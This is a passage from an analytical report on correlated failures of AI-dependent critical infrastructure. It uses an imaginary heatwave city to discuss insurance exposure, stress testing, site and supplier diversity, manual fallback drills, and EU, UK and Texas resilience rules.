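Sienicki and Sienicki also show that expected losses add up the same way whether or not the losses are dependent. In the imaginary city, shared heat made a triple failure thousands of times more likely but left the average number of failures unchanged. An assessor who reports only average losses could therefore miss the danger. The sum is correct only if the assessor estimates each loss within the connected system. A hospital outage, for instance, may kill more people when the phones are down too.

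Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that the institutions and infrastructure that prevent a disaster may be needed to recover from it, so an assessor should not treat prevention and recovery as independent layers. They call their analysis conceptual and give no failure rates or probability of extinction, so it is more useful for deciding what to ask than for estimating the risk.

None of these AI assessments appears to test what would happen if power, staff and models were lost at once. The closest existing requirement, the nuclear one, covers power and cooling but not AI. The law that led to RAND's assessment also requires the US government to run an exercise testing its strategy for catastrophes. That exercise could start by assuming that the AI models are unavailable, the power is off and half the staff are absent.

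### What insurers can and cannot absorb

Insurers have a financial reason to care about shared causes because they rely on most clients not claiming in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, total claims will almost always be between $70 million and $130 million.

Now suppose the businesses all use the same AI model, and once in 250 years it fails and causes that loss at half of them. Each business's annual chance of a loss is still 1%, so average claims stay at $100 million a year. But claims fall to about $80 million in ordinary years and reach about $5 billion in the year the model fails.

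EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to cover losses in all but the worst year in 200. In this example, about $108 million would be enough, because the AI failure is slightly too rare to affect the requirement. Supervisors and insurers also use specific disaster scenarios, which can reveal a loss just beyond that cut-off.

On 19 July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. It expected cyber insurance to cover only 10–20% of that.

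Many cyber policies already exclude failures of the power grid or the internet. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to use standard clauses from the data company Verisk that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

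These exclusions show that insurers take shared AI failures seriously, but not how likely those failures are. They also leave clients to bear the losses. A hospital that loses its triage software during a heatwave blackout may find that its policy excludes both the blackout and the AI failure.

### Testing many firms against one shock

Banking supervisors address shared causes by applying the same scenario to many firms. In 2009, US supervisors tested the 19 largest bank holding companies against one severe recession and found that ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital in total.

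The Bank of England later tested how firms would affect one another. In an exercise that ended in 2024, it asked roughly 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to a market shock, then asked again in light of the others' responses. Some funds had expected to borrow from banks that did not intend to lend to them. Utilities could likewise count on help they would not get if several relied on one repair contractor, and reviewing each plan separately would not reveal the problem.

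*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) takes an approach used by financial supervisors and applies it to AI. British financial firms must identify their important services, map what each depends on and set a limit on how much disruption is tolerable. They must then show that they can stay within that limit in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The EU has similar rules. The British government can also put suppliers under direct supervision if the whole sector depends on them, and commentators expect these to include major AI and cloud companies.

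Shelby argues that most rules for trustworthy AI do not cover this risk. A bank may have no way to continue if a supplier withdraws a model, even if the model is accurate, fair and well documented. A Bank of England survey published in 2024 found that about three-quarters of financial firms in Britain used AI.

Shelby also finds a weakness in resilience rules, which usually measure how long a service is down. An AI model can answer every request on time while its answers gradually get worse. For example, if a bank starts lending to a new kind of customer, its credit model may misjudge these customers without any outage. Shelby therefore wants firms to decide in advance how inaccurate a model can become before they treat it as failed.

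In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to do more about AI and to run stress tests specific to it. In May, British supervisors and the Treasury issued a joint statement on advanced AI and cyber resilience.

### A procedure for the heatwave city

A fairly simple assessment of the imaginary city can combine these methods. It begins with a map of what each service and its backup need. The map has to include the equipment that supports the backups, because losing that equipment can disable a backup, as happened at Fukushima.

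| | Grid dispatch | Hospital triage | Weather warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the program runs | Data centre A | Data centre A | Data centre A |
| Source of temperature forecast | Supplier X | Supplier X | Supplier X |
| Backup | Spare server | Paper protocol | On-call forecaster |
| What the backup needs | Data centre A | Enough practised nurses | A healthy forecaster and a phone network |

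Shelby suggests ranking AI dependencies by how critical they are and how easily they could be replaced. Data centre A ranks first here because all three services depend on it and moving them during a heatwave would be difficult.

The assessors then choose shocks that could affect several entries on the map. One is extreme heat, which they should consider at several temperatures, including some above the local record. London's two hospital data centres coped with 37°C but failed at about 40°C, so testing only the lower temperature would have missed the failure. Other shocks include a faulty software update and a forecast from supplier X that is several degrees too low. They should also include a case in which the data centre is lost for no stated reason.

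Assessors estimate how likely each part is to fail during each shock. A yearly average failure rate can't replace these estimates. Assessors should ask the cooling engineer how likely the plant is to fail at 42°C, and the hospital how many nurses would come to work after a week of hot nights. Design limits, sickness records and drills can inform the answers, although some will be guesses.

Next, the assessors should look for backups that would be unavailable when needed. The spare dispatch server stops when the data centre does, so dispatch has no backup in this case. Triage and warnings still have their backups, but illness or a power cut could disable both. The assessors should also check whether two plans rely on the same person, generator or contractor.

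A forecast that is too low needs separate treatment because all three programs would keep running, so nobody would know to call in the backup staff. The city has to decide beforehand how large a forecast error counts as a failure, then estimate how often all three services would be unprepared.

Finally, the assessors combine the estimates and report a range. These figures are invented and cover only heat that stops the data centre:

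| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extreme heat in a year | 0.5% | 1% | 3% |
| Chance that the heat stops the data centre | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Chance that both remaining backups then fail | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of losing all three services in a year | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 140 |

The low figure for the backups assumes that each has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the other. The high figure assumes that they usually fail together. The true risk is probably well inside the range, because it would reach either end only if all the estimates were too high or all were too low.

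The city can use the same calculation to compare shocks. Suppose a faulty update arrives in 2% of years and stops all three programs half the time. If it arrives in mild weather, when both remaining backups fail only once in 1,000 times, the city loses all three services in about 1 year in 100,000. In the middle case, heat is 30 times as likely to cause this loss, mainly because heat also affects the people who would take over.

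Assessors should investigate the backups first, because that estimate varies by a factor of 40, while the estimates for the heat and the data centre each vary by a factor of six. An unannounced drill during a hot week, with the software switched off in a simulation, would probably narrow the overall range more than a better climate projection. The report should also name any shocks that the assessors left out, such as a cyberattack during the heatwave, so that nobody mistakes the result for the city's total risk.

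## Measures that reduce shared failure, and their costs

No single measure would fix both the imaginary city's shared data centre and its fragile backups. A second data centre would not solve a hospital's shortage of nurses, and giving nurses more practice would not help dispatch electricity. Most protective measures remove only one shared dependency, and somebody has to pay for them every year, including the many years without a disaster.

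### Sites in different climates and on different grids

A spare server in another building protects against the failure of one cooling plant, but only a site with different weather protects against a heatwave that would hit both buildings. The two London hospital data centres that failed together were less than two miles apart. Distance alone is a poor guide to whether two sites will be hot at the same time, because the jet-stream pattern that Kornhuber and colleagues found can bring heat to North America and eastern Europe in the same week. A site on a cool coast 300 km away may be safer than an inland one on another continent. Distant sites can also fail together if they share a power grid. In April 2025 one blackout cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal, so a company with copies of its service in Madrid and Lisbon would have needed generators in both cities.

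Placing sites far apart adds a small delay. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a site 1,000 km away adds 10 milliseconds to each round trip. That can be too slow for a bank that records every payment at both sites before confirming it, but it hardly matters to a dispatch program that recalculates every few minutes.

Spare capacity costs much more. If an operator spreads the work evenly, the surviving sites need enough room for the work of any that fail:

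| Number of sites | Extra capacity if one can fail | Extra capacity if two can fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | No cover possible |
| 3 | 50% | 200% |
| 4 | 33% | 100% |
| 6 | 20% | 50% |

An operator with four sites needs three times as much spare capacity to cover losing two at once to heat as to cover losing only one. Choosing sites with different weather can therefore save money, but it does not protect against a faulty update that reaches all of them.

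### Reserves of power and water

Batteries, generators and tanks let a site work without the network, but only until they run out. Large US blackouts have typically lasted about five days, so a hospital with two days of fuel depends on deliveries. Suppose ten such hospitals share a supplier that can refill three tanks a day. Each hospital's plan looks sound by itself, but in a regional blackout the ten hospitals together need five refills a day, so two-fifths of the fuel they need never arrives.

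Reserves also depend on the equipment around them. When Hurricane Sandy flooded New York in 2012, Bellevue Hospital had generators on its 13th floor but fuel pumps in the basement, so people had to carry fuel up the stairs. A short monthly test of the generators would not have revealed that weakness.

In a heatwave, solar panels with a battery may complement a diesel generator better than a second diesel generator would, because solar panels produce most on sunny days. Operators can make cooling independent of the water supply by replacing cooling towers that evaporate water with equipment that cools with air alone. That equipment generally needs more electricity, so they would draw more power on the hottest afternoons.

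### Grids that can split and restart

Engineers can prepare part of a grid to disconnect and run alone as an island, or as a microgrid if it covers only a campus or district. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, a microgrid in Sendai helped keep a university hospital supplied while the surrounding grid was down. But keeping an island running is harder than disconnecting it, and Italy's grid collapsed within minutes of becoming an island in 2003.

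A grid split into islands needs more reserve power because the islands can't share it. Suppose demand in each of ten districts typically differs from its forecast by 10 megawatts, independently of the others, and engineers keep three times the typical error in reserve. Ten separate islands need 300 megawatts of reserve, while a joined grid needs only about 95, because errors in different districts partly cancel out. The gap narrows in a heatwave, when demand may exceed the forecast everywhere. A sensible compromise is to keep the grid joined, split it only in an emergency, and ration power in any island that runs short.

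If the whole grid fails, engineers need power stations that can start without outside electricity, an ability called black start. After the grid collapse of April 2025, Portugal restarted from two of its own stations, one hydroelectric and one gas-fired, and Spain also drew power from France and Morocco. Spain had its transmission grid working again in about 16 hours. This is good evidence that restarting works, though the weather was mild and France and Morocco still had power.

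In the freeze of February 2021, more than half of Texas's black-start generators, which restart the grid after a total blackout, had problems at some point. Texas narrowly avoided one, so it never needed them. The cold that threatened the grid had also affected the generators meant to restart it. A region where heat threatens the grid should therefore check that its black-start generators can start on its hottest day.

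### Manual operation that people practise

In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. Manual operation worked because the companies still had manual switches and people who knew how to use them.

Regular practice without AI reduces the benefit of automation. Suppose AI dispatch saves a utility $6 million a year in fuel. If staff run the grid without it one day a month, the utility loses about $200,000 of that saving each year. It also accepts a slightly higher risk of human error, so it will probably choose days with mild weather. Staff then practise only the easiest version of the job and need a simulator for harder conditions, such as a hot afternoon with wrong readings and half the team absent.

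Ghanem points out that a person who reads the machine's answer before forming a view is no longer an independent check, so in a drill the crew should decide before seeing it. Ghanem also wants people to keep the authority to halt an automated system as a last resort, because a fault could affect all of its internal checks. In the city's control room, that authority is of little use unless the crew can run the grid after halting the system.

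### Which computers to switch off first

When supply runs short, grid operators cut off some customers to keep the rest connected. They usually try to spare hospitals, and a plan agreed beforehand can also put data centres among the first to be cut off. A 2025 Texas law takes a step towards this by requiring new sites that draw at least 75 megawatts to have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply during such a shortage.

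The order for cutting power should rank programs as well as buildings, because switching off a whole data centre could also shut down a hospital's triage software. Training an AI model can usually stop and resume later from a saved copy, but triage and dispatch cannot wait. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours by slowing less urgent work. The trial was small and Emerald AI sells this technology, but the result suggests that operators can save power without stopping everything.

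Customers whose work stops bear the loss, and operators have to settle how to handle it in contracts before the emergency. Operators also have to stagger the cuts in power use to avoid a sudden surplus of power like the one in Virginia in July 2024.

### When a second supplier does not help

Diversity has worked well in communications. *Into the next generation of digital protection* (2025) credits the replacement of telephone monopolies by several networks with huge gains in reliability. Rival networks can have their own cables and exchanges. Rival AI products often share much more, and Ghanem lists six kinds of overlap:

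| What two AI systems may share | Does a different vendor remove it? |
|---|---|
| Training data | Usually not |
| The base model they descend from | Partly |
| Training methods and vendor | Yes |
| Tools, instructions and reference documents | No |
| The method of checking answers | No |
| The standard that the check applies | No |

The two vendors may also rent servers from the same cloud company. Alexander (2026), in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*, reports that chief risk officers and regulators see this concentration as a barrier to resilience. A clearing house, which stands between the buyers and sellers in financial markets, could use two cloud vendors that both draw power from the same substation. Two suppliers that depend on the same lenders could also fail in the same downturn. According to Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its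 financing fails?*, lenders and investors may decide whether a service continues when its AI supplier is in financial trouble.

Each extra system also brings its own flaws. The Space Shuttle had four computers running the same main software and a fifth running a backup written by another company. A timing fault between the two programs delayed the first launch by two days in April 1981. No crew ever had to use the backup in flight, so nobody knows whether it would have saved a crew.

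Maintenance can remove much of the benefit of running different programs. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws a year, and a team fixes each in a week. The program is exposed for ten weeks a year. If the same team maintains three such programs and divides its time equally, each fix takes three weeks and each program is exposed for 30 weeks a year. An attacker with one flaw can reach only a third of the services, but at least one program nearly always has an unfixed flaw.

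A weaker second model can also increase the number of ordinary mistakes. If the best model misses 2% of overloads and the second misses 6%, giving each half the region's substations raises the average miss rate from 2% to 4%. Running both models at every substation and letting either raise the alarm would catch more overloads but produce more false alarms. Voting has limits too. When three AI-written programs voted in Ron and colleagues' test, much of the average improvement came from outvoting one very poor program.

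### One excellent system or several

A simple rule compares what several systems save in a disaster with what they cost the rest of the time. Let q be the yearly chance that a given system fails everywhere it runs, and s the share of those failures that would also disable all the alternatives. D(1) is the damage if every service fails, and D(1/k) is the damage if only the services using one of k systems fail. Several systems are better than one if

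q(1 − s)[D(1) − kD(1/k)] > yearly cost of extra ordinary errors and maintenance

The left side is the average damage avoided each year. If losing half the services does exactly half the damage of losing all of them, the bracket is zero, and using two systems only replaces one large failure with two smaller ones. Diversity is worthwhile when losing all the services does much more than twice the damage of losing half, for instance because the surviving half can help the other half.

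Suppose a region can use one dispatch model, or two that each run half of it. A failure of the whole region would cost $10 billion, but a failure of half would cost only $1 billion. Each model has a 1% chance per year of failing everywhere it runs. If 40% of those failures are shared, using two models saves an average of 0.01 × 0.6 × $8 billion, or $48 million a year, where $8 billion is the cost of one full failure minus that of two separate half failures. If the second model adds $30 million a year in errors and maintenance, it is worth using. If 80% of failures are shared, the saving falls to $16 million, and the region should keep one model. The two choices break even when 62.5% of failures are shared.

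The region can also keep the excellent model and add a simple backup of a different kind, such as a controller with fixed rules that wastes fuel but keeps the grid within safe limits. Because this backup runs only when the main model stops, its ordinary errors matter much less. This is often the best choice when a failure is obvious and the backup can take over in time. It does not protect against a wrong answer that looks normal, so staff also need an independent check, such as comparing the forecast with measured demand every hour.

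### Why owners buy too little protection

Suppose a black-start generator would cost a utility $3 million a year and reduce expected annual losses by $1 million for the utility and $9 million for its customers and neighbours. Together they would gain $7 million a year, but the utility would lose $2 million, so it does not buy the generator. Competition makes this worse, because a company without spare capacity offers the same service at a lower price on ordinary days.

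Companies may prefer to fail together. The economists Acharya and Yorulmazer showed in 2007 that if governments tend to rescue banks when many are in trouble at once, banks have a reason to take the same risks. A utility choosing an AI supplier could have a similar incentive, because it may be blamed less for failing alongside other utilities than for picking an unusual supplier and failing alone.

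One remedy is to pay for the benefit directly, as many grid operators do with power stations that keep a black-start ability. Another is to set a minimum. PCAST, a council that advises the US president on science, recommended goals that define the minimum service critical infrastructure must still deliver. Owners can then choose the cheapest way to meet the goal, but somebody has to test whether they can meet it.

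Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that protective measures will become difficult and prohibitively expensive once AI is built into critical infrastructure, and that the current investment boom can cover their cost. Their argument is plausible for a new data centre, where the builder can still choose the site and the cooling. It is less convincing for nurses and control-room crews, because the companies investing in AI do not employ them.

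### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's main law on this subject is the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (European Union, 2022), which is meant to ensure that essential services continue without obstruction. It replaced a narrower directive on energy and transport, and member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical operators, according to DLA Piper's *CER Directive enters a new phase as "critical entity" designation deadline arrives* (2026). A critical operator must assess its risks, including its dependence on other sectors, and take measures to keep working. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Designation Letter* (2026) adds that operators have ten months from notification to comply, must report incidents within 24 hours and can face fines linked to their turnover. For an operator notified in August 2026, those duties start in June 2027.

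Enforcement has so far been against governments. In April 2026 the European Commission announced in *Commission decides to refer Bulgaria, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain* (2026) that it was taking these six countries and Sweden to court for failing to write the directive into national law. Teige (2026), in *Denmark Misses a Security Deadline*, reports that Denmark was still identifying its critical operators in November. As adopted in 2022, the directive also exempts banks and digital infrastructure from most of the operators' duties, because other EU laws cover them. A hospital and the data centre it depends on are therefore subject to different rules and often have different supervisors.

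The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Its supervisors collected data on the firms' technology contracts, assessed how hard each supplier would be to replace, and published a list of critical suppliers (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The 19 suppliers on the list include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (National Technology News, *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*). Supervisors can now see which firms share which supplier, information the city's assessors would find very useful.

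Supervisors can inspect these suppliers and make recommendations. If a supplier refuses to cooperate with an inspection or a request for information, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for at most six months. They do not appear to have fined anyone yet. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control the regulators will have over cloud companies, since the list covers only some EU subsidiaries. Walker (2026) reports in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* that outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under the act.

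Britain, outside the EU, has a similar system. Its Treasury named five more critical suppliers in November 2026, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

The Texas law on large electricity users has been in force since June 2025. Its disconnection rule covers only sites that connect to the grid after 2025, so existing data centres are exempt. Texas rarely has to cut off customers, so there is little evidence of how well the rule works. The law is much narrower than the European laws, but it is more specific about what must happen during a shortage.

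### Resilience, prevention or less automation

Governments also disagree with their advisers, and the advisers with one another, about where to put the effort. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues for several kinds of defence against AI risks and calls resilience the most neglected. It criticises people who rely mainly on slowing AI development and people who try to protect existing institutions by limiting the use of AI. According to the paper, slowing down can provide valuable time but becomes an obstacle when the goal is to preserve the status quo.

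General resilience is valuable because nobody can list every hazard. A crew that can run the grid by hand is useful after a heatwave, a faulty update or a cyberattack. Trump, Mitoulis and colleagues study this "threat-agnostic" approach for infrastructure, and the US nuclear regulator's order after Fukushima follows a similar principle.

Protecting against one hazard can be cheaper than building an all-purpose backup if that hazard accounts for most of the risk. In the heatwave city's own assessment, heat was 30 times as likely as a faulty update to stop all three services, so better cooling and shade might save more lives per dollar than an all-purpose backup. But this approach relies on the assessment being right. Before the July 2022 heatwave, Guy's Hospital received less attention than St Thomas' because only St Thomas' had previously had trouble.

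Limiting automation is the most direct way to keep a human fallback, but it can also keep safer technology out of use. Kapoor and colleagues criticize resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. However, a lower average accident rate does not show that the cars are safe in a disaster, so a city could welcome them and still require proof that they can cope with one, as the engineer Philip Koopman suggests.

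Much of the disagreement depends on how fast critical services will come to rely on AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that safety concerns keep adoption decades behind invention in many high-stakes fields. It cites a tool for detecting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. If adoption stays slow, institutions have time to build fallbacks and need few new limits. Pendleton and colleagues think adoption is already moving too fast for the safeguards. They compare it to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyberattacks they still struggle with.

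Recent figures partly support both views. Internet Policy Review reports that about half of England's hospital trusts have AI tools that help read chest X-rays, and that 86% of British financial firms use AI. The argument depends on how many hospitals or banks could no longer work without AI, but these figures measure only availability and use.

The approaches can be combined by making the degree of automation depend on how well the fallback works. Ghanem proposes something close to this for software security, with five levels of autonomy and criteria that include how serious a mistake would be, whether people could reverse it and how quickly they would have to act. In the city, a regulator could let the AI dispatch power unattended as long as the crew keeps passing unannounced manual drills. If the crew failed a drill, a person would have to approve each decision until the crew passed another.
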